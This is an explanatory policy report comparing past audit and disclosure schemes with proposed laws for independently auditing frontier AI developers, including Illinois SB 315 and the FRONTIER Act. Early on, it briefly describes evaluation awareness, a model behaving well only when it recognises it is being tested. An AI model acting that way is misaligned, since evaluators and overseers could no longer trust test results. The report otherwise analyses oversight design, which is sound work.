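AI developers choose their outside assessors, as the plants in Gujarat did. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for waiting periods when people move between auditing and the AI industry, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat results are good evidence that such changes can matter.

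The results of the environmental audit experiment are weaker evidence that independent funding is enough. Like the auditors in that experiment, an AI evaluator funded by donations is not paid by the company it examines. But the plants could not refuse the auditors assigned to them, while AI evaluators still need the developer's permission.

Auditors in the experiment arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. A model that recognises when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may likewise behave well only during the test. The colleges came unannounced, and the closest equivalent for a model is to inspect records of its ordinary use.

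The rechecks worked because two honest teams that measure the same outlet with the same methods should get similar readings. Honest AI evaluators can get very different results, as OpenAI and the AI Security Institute did when they tested GPT-6 Astra. A regulator that paid evaluators according to how closely a second result matched the first would often penalize them for using a different method.

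Rechecks work better for plain facts, such as whether a filter was running or how many people answered a survey. A surprise check of the platforms where Anthropic's contractors tested its models might have found the missing biological weapons filters much sooner than the company did.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the experiment's first year, and far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. They would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing, an assignment could last several years. An outside body could do the same for AI by appointing an evaluator for a fixed term that the developer could not cut short.

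### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Public grades are meant to improve businesses' conduct by informing their customers. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. The grades came from official health inspections, so restaurants could not choose their grader. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. They argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the fall in admissions, so the restaurants themselves appeared to have improved.

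The study became a leading example of the case for disclosure, but its health result is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and found that the 20% fall did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

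In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. In new checks, they still found a clear decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of southern California. If the grades caused the decline, they must also have helped people in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether one county's cards could have had so large an effect across the region at once, and the outbreak is the simpler explanation.

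New York City's figures are more encouraging. After the city introduced letter grades for restaurants, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg, whose research produced the figure, say only that the grades coincided with the decline.

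Grades can also become less informative over time. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. A restaurant that benefits from a lenient inspector has no reason to complain, so these faults can persist unless someone compares inspectors with one another.

Grades for AI companies are also simple and public, and a company may want to avoid a bad one. But restaurant inspectors see the kitchen, while the people who grade AI companies work mostly from documents. Diners have a reason to check a restaurant's grade, because a dirty kitchen could make them ill. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could harm millions of people who never used it, and the model's customers may care more about its price and abilities than about the developer's grade.

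### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were.

This adjustment could cover only what was in the records, and a surgeon who examines a patient knows more. So surgeons could improve their figures by turning away patients who were sicker than they looked on paper. Even a perfectly fair adjustment might not have reassured them, since a few unlucky deaths could put a surgeon at the bottom of the list. In a survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

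*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, using the records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It measured how ill patients had been by their hospital use in the year before. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill, relative to the trend elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can hardly turn away, showed no such drop in illness.

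Hospitals performed more bypass operations on heart attack patients, but only on the healthier ones. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may suit difficult cases better. Overall, costs still rose and health worsened, especially for the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run, but left open whether hospitals would improve over a longer period.

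Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements in care, but most had looked only at patients who had the operation. A hypothetical example shows how leaving out the other patients can mislead. Suppose 800 patients have mild disease and 200 have severe disease. Surgery kills 2% of the mild patients and 10% of the severe ones, while 20% of severe patients die without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 patients die, a rate of 3.6%. If they turn away 100 severe patients, 26 of the 900 surgical patients die and the published death rate falls to 2.9%. But 20 of the 100 patients they turned away also die, so total deaths rise from 36 to 46.

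An AI developer can similarly improve its results by choosing which model, version or part of its work an outsider examines, or by quietly leaving an assessment that is going badly, which METR's spring pilot allowed. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by studying all heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery. An AI assessor could likewise list every model a developer runs, including internal ones, and every assessment started, including those the company ended early.

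A grade based on the problems found would also penalise developers for looking for them. A company that commissions difficult tests of its most capable model will discover more problems than one that runs easy tests. Raters would have to adjust for how hard each company looked, but the company, like the surgeons, would know more about that than the raters.

Surgeons and AI developers may both avoid work that could earn them a bad grade, but the effects on other people differ. A patient whom a surgeon turns away is still ill, whereas the public may be safer if a company decides not to build or release a dangerous model. The harm comes when the company keeps using the model internally and leaves it out of the assessment.

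### No accident record to check against

Researchers could check credit ratings against defaults, pollution audits against repeat measurements, and restaurant and surgery grades against hospital records. Ho and colleagues used such a check to overturn a celebrated result 16 years later.

No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check whether companies with better grades, or models with better scores, cause fewer of them. Smaller incidents during testing provide some data, but the totals depend on how hard each company looked and what it counted as an incident, so a careful company can easily have a worse record than a careless one.

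The numbers would be more comparable if companies used the same definition of a near miss, had to file reports and faced surprise checks of their logs. But anyone using them would still have to predict a rare disaster from frequent small failures. Credit agencies had decades of experience with ordinary defaults, but their ratings failed on a kind of security for which that experience was a poor guide.

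## Laws and proposals for independent audits

Industrial plants in Gujarat submitted audits because state law required them to, and an Illinois law will place a similar duty on large frontier developers from 2028. California has started to regulate AI auditors, a bill in Congress would license them, and six technology companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. None of these measures requires developers to get a favourable audit before releasing a model. They differ in who reads the auditor's findings and what happens when the findings are bad.

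### A published opinion in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in early July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the law's other requirements resemble those in California's SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

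The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to hire an auditor annually. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace a strict one the next year.

Auditors may see the unredacted versions of published documents and any other materials they reasonably need. The developer can make them work on its premises and forbid copying. The law does not mention interviews with staff or tests of a model, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue for it.

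The auditor's report states whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main section, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The law entitles state officials only to the redacted version, so they may learn little more than the public does.

The main section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has grounds to check a developer's voluntary reports as well as its compulsory ones. The auditor must judge whether the developer's safety framework covers the required subjects and whether the developer follows it, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

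If an audit finds a breach, or if the required audit is missing, the Attorney General can sue the developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An unfavorable audit does not trigger a penalty automatically, and a favorable one does not protect the developer from lawsuits.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with four co-sponsors on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines a yearly compliance audit with a continuing assessment of the largest developers.

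The compliance audit applies to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Its terms closely follow the Illinois law, with two important differences. The federal auditor would have an explicit right of access to staff and systems, but would check only whether the developer followed its own framework, so misleading statements elsewhere could fall outside the audit.

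Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including the risk from models the developer uses only internally.

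Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the risk is acceptable, but at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it is not. Current tests probably can't distinguish between these two probabilities. The standard also allows a more profitable model to carry more risk, even though the people harmed by a disaster may not share in the profits.

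A verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will carry out any recommended fixes, and the verifier would then have another seven days to say whether those plans are adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If a verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that.

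The bill would not automatically block the release of a model with an unfixed fault, although the department's regulations could require some fixes. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order could lead to a fine of up to $10 million a day.

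Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but thinks this power comes too late. It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Under the bill, if a model that a licensed verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A favourable report would not give the developer the same protection.

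Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had supported a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte.

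The original bill would override state rules on audits of frontier AI, including those in Illinois. Trahan's reported rewrite would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Board reports and a proposed testing body

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord. It calls for four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to read the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems.

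The board committee that receives the audit can overrule managers who want to release a model quickly. But the National Law Review notes that the accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish. OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. The terms of those assessments show how much each company can still decide for itself.

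Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, came closer to proposing a check before release in a July essay, which called for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. She does not report any agreement on what would happen to a model that failed. Such a body would resemble the Authority only if it could penalise its members.

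### Rules for the auditors

California's two 2026 laws deal with auditors rather than developers. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for verifiers, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in California, this rule could also affect who conducts the audits Illinois requires. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license verifiers, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

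| Measure | Who audits | Who chooses and pays | Standard | How often | What the public sees | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent third party | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | The law's main duties, including the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report | The Attorney General can sue over the breach |
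| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | A competent third party | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer's own framework | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million a day for the breach |
| FRONTIER Act: assessment | A federally licensed verifier | The developer chooses; regulations will cover funding and conflicts of interest | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months | A summary and a redacted report | The developer must respond; the government can suspend a model if danger is imminent |
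| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | The company chooses; payment not specified | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Not specified | Nothing required | The board committee is to ensure that the company fixes problems |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Not specified | Working groups will set it | No audit required | Not specified | Unregistered auditors may not work |
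| Hassabis's standards body | An industry body | Not settled | Not settled | Before deployment | Not settled | Not settled |

The fines vary greatly. A developer that was 90 days late with its compliance audit could owe $90 million under the federal bill but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### How much confidence an audit can give

These measures all use the word "audit" or a similar term, but an auditor who only reads a company's documents can conclude much less than one who can search its systems. Brundage and colleagues proposed the four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear.

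At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information the company gives them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular AI system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and also assess risks across the company. At levels 3 and 4, they assume progressively less when they examine the company's systems and organisation. Level 4 is the only level at which auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about something important.

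A clean audit result is more informative when the auditor has more access, because faults are harder to hide or overlook. An auditor doing a level 1 audit of the customer product could have missed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which affected the platforms where contractors tested its models. An auditor assessing the whole company would have had more reason to ask about those platforms.

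Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally, in which they include systems up to a year behind the best. Level 1 matches the best current practice, so companies could meet it without new methods. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, because an assessment of a single system misses risks that arise elsewhere in the company. They also want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund the research and pilots needed for levels 3 and 4, which are not yet feasible.

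Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became compulsory. But the paper also calls for a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, which would constrain those organisations.

Neither the Illinois law nor the federal bill sets an assurance level. An Illinois audit would cover the whole company but could rely mostly on company documents, so it would have some of the breadth of level 2 but not necessarily its depth. The federal verifier's access to staff, records and systems looks closer to level 2, as does METR's access at Anthropic.

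### Claims and checks

A developer commits itself to claims about its models and safeguards in a risk report, and an auditor checks whether those claims are true. An auditor of Anthropic's February report, for example, would have asked for all 16 answers to the employee survey and found that one was missing.

An audit is also weaker when the company has not said publicly how safe its models are and why, because the auditor has no stated argument to test and readers have none to hold the company to later. METR's spring assessment of four companies shows that outsiders can still estimate risk without a company's public argument. But writing a report also forces the developer to set out what it knows.

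A safety report may leave out the most important problem, so auditors need to do more than check its claims. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and change the audit's scope when something unexpected comes up. The Illinois law has no such provision, so an auditor might check every sentence in a report without looking for what is missing.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a yearly audit would cover two to four of them, and an error could influence several decisions before anyone found it. The federal bill would fit this schedule better because it calls for assessments every six months. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit state the assumptions behind its findings, and that the findings lapse automatically once those assumptions fail.

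An auditor who arrives months after a decision also needs records made at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. The bill and the Illinois law set how long companies must keep audit reports, but contain much less about recording safety decisions as staff make them. If nobody wrote down why a team skipped a test, an auditor asking a year later may hear only the explanation the company prefers.

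### Enough auditors and a standard to use

The most practical objection is that too few people can do this work. METR's six staff at Anthropic already have more documents than they can read, according to one critic, and every large developer would need an auditor each year. If the law required audits before there were enough competent auditors, developers might hire firms that could check paperwork but not judge the quality of a safety test.

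The federal bill would partly address this by making verification compulsory only a year after the department licensed its first verifier with room for a client. If officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and then licensed a verifier at once, developers would have about 18 months from enactment to hire one, and the first report could come six months later. But a single verifier with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. If no verifier qualified, the requirement would never take effect.

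Verifiers could also subcontract specialised work, so a small biosecurity group could contribute without assessing a whole company. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry. Illinois has no similar delay, although developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk suggested rival companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise, but they would benefit from delaying a competitor.

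Auditors also have no agreed standard to apply. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these come from fields such as accounting and do not cover how to judge an AI model.

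Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that fixed technical standards would soon be out of date. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the Act the most promising bill so far, partly because it would license organisations to judge a developer's framework instead of writing detailed standards into law. Each verifier would propose its own methods, and the department would have to find them adequate before granting a licence.

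This flexibility could let developers choose the most lenient licensed verifier, as banks could look for the most generous credit rating. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that had approved models without adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had found the fault and recommended a suitable fix. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before anything revealed its mistakes.

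Immunity would also weaken discipline on verifiers, because they would have little to fear from victims' lawsuits. The Transparency Coalition argues that fear of ruin keeps accountants honest, citing the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. But few organisations might accept the work if one honest mistake could make them liable for billions of dollars in damage. Assigning verifiers to developers, which the bill does not do, would reduce the problem of weak discipline without exposing verifiers to that liability.

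### A clean audit of a dangerous model

An auditor can also approve a company's procedures while its model remains dangerous. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards only if a model scores above 80% on a hacking test. The model scores 75% because the test is badly designed, so the developer releases it without them. An Illinois auditor could correctly report that the developer had followed its framework.

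Fathom has promoted licensed verifiers as the answer to this problem. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom staff member, describes verification as a "crash test" of the product, in contrast to an audit of whether a company kept its word. The July bill only partly fits that description. Verifiers would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, so they could reject the 80% threshold. But they would assess the company's framework and practices, and would not have to test every model before release.

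A new model could therefore reach customers between two six-monthly reports. The government could order an extra assessment after a substantial change, and the verifier would have to correct a favourable finding that no longer held, but both might happen only after the release.

Testing only the product would miss faults in the company's practices, and auditing only the practices would miss faults in the product. Leading developers therefore need both checks, and a favourable result from one should not excuse them from the other.

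### Small companies

Audits could favour large companies that can easily afford them. The thresholds in Illinois and the federal bill limit this effect by exempting small companies that build products on someone else's model. They would also exempt a developer that spent billions on a powerful model but had hardly any revenue, however dangerous the model was. A threshold based on spending alone would cover that developer without affecting most small firms.

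Licensing may be a bigger obstacle for small auditors than audits are for small developers, because stricter qualification requirements leave fewer auditors to compete. The White House accord raises a different problem for small developers, who, the Cato Institute notes, had no say when larger companies agreed on practices that courts might later treat as the industry standard.

### Voluntary promises

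The accord has no penalties and does not bind a new developer that never signed it. The Cato Institute still sees advantages in the voluntary approach. Companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes and choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might also be able to act against a company that publicly made these promises and broke them.

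California's lawsuit against OpenAI is based on a similar idea, that public assurances about safety can be misleading business practices. Under the accord, a company could hardly deny failing to hire an external auditor, but it could argue for years about whether its controls were "robust". Without published audit reports, regulators might not know there was a broken promise to investigate.

The Cato Institute also worries that enforcement would be unpredictable. The accord does not specify what sanctions the government could use, or whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. A statute could settle both questions, and the accord itself states that turning its commitments into law may make sense.

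Even a compulsory audit changes little if nobody has to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common measurements, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults, and clear responsibility for each step. Illinois provides for publication but does not directly require a developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations. The federal bill would go further, requiring the developer to answer each set of recommendations and the verifier to judge that answer. If a law also set a deadline for fixing serious faults and let the government restrict the model when the developer missed it, the government could act before the danger became imminent.
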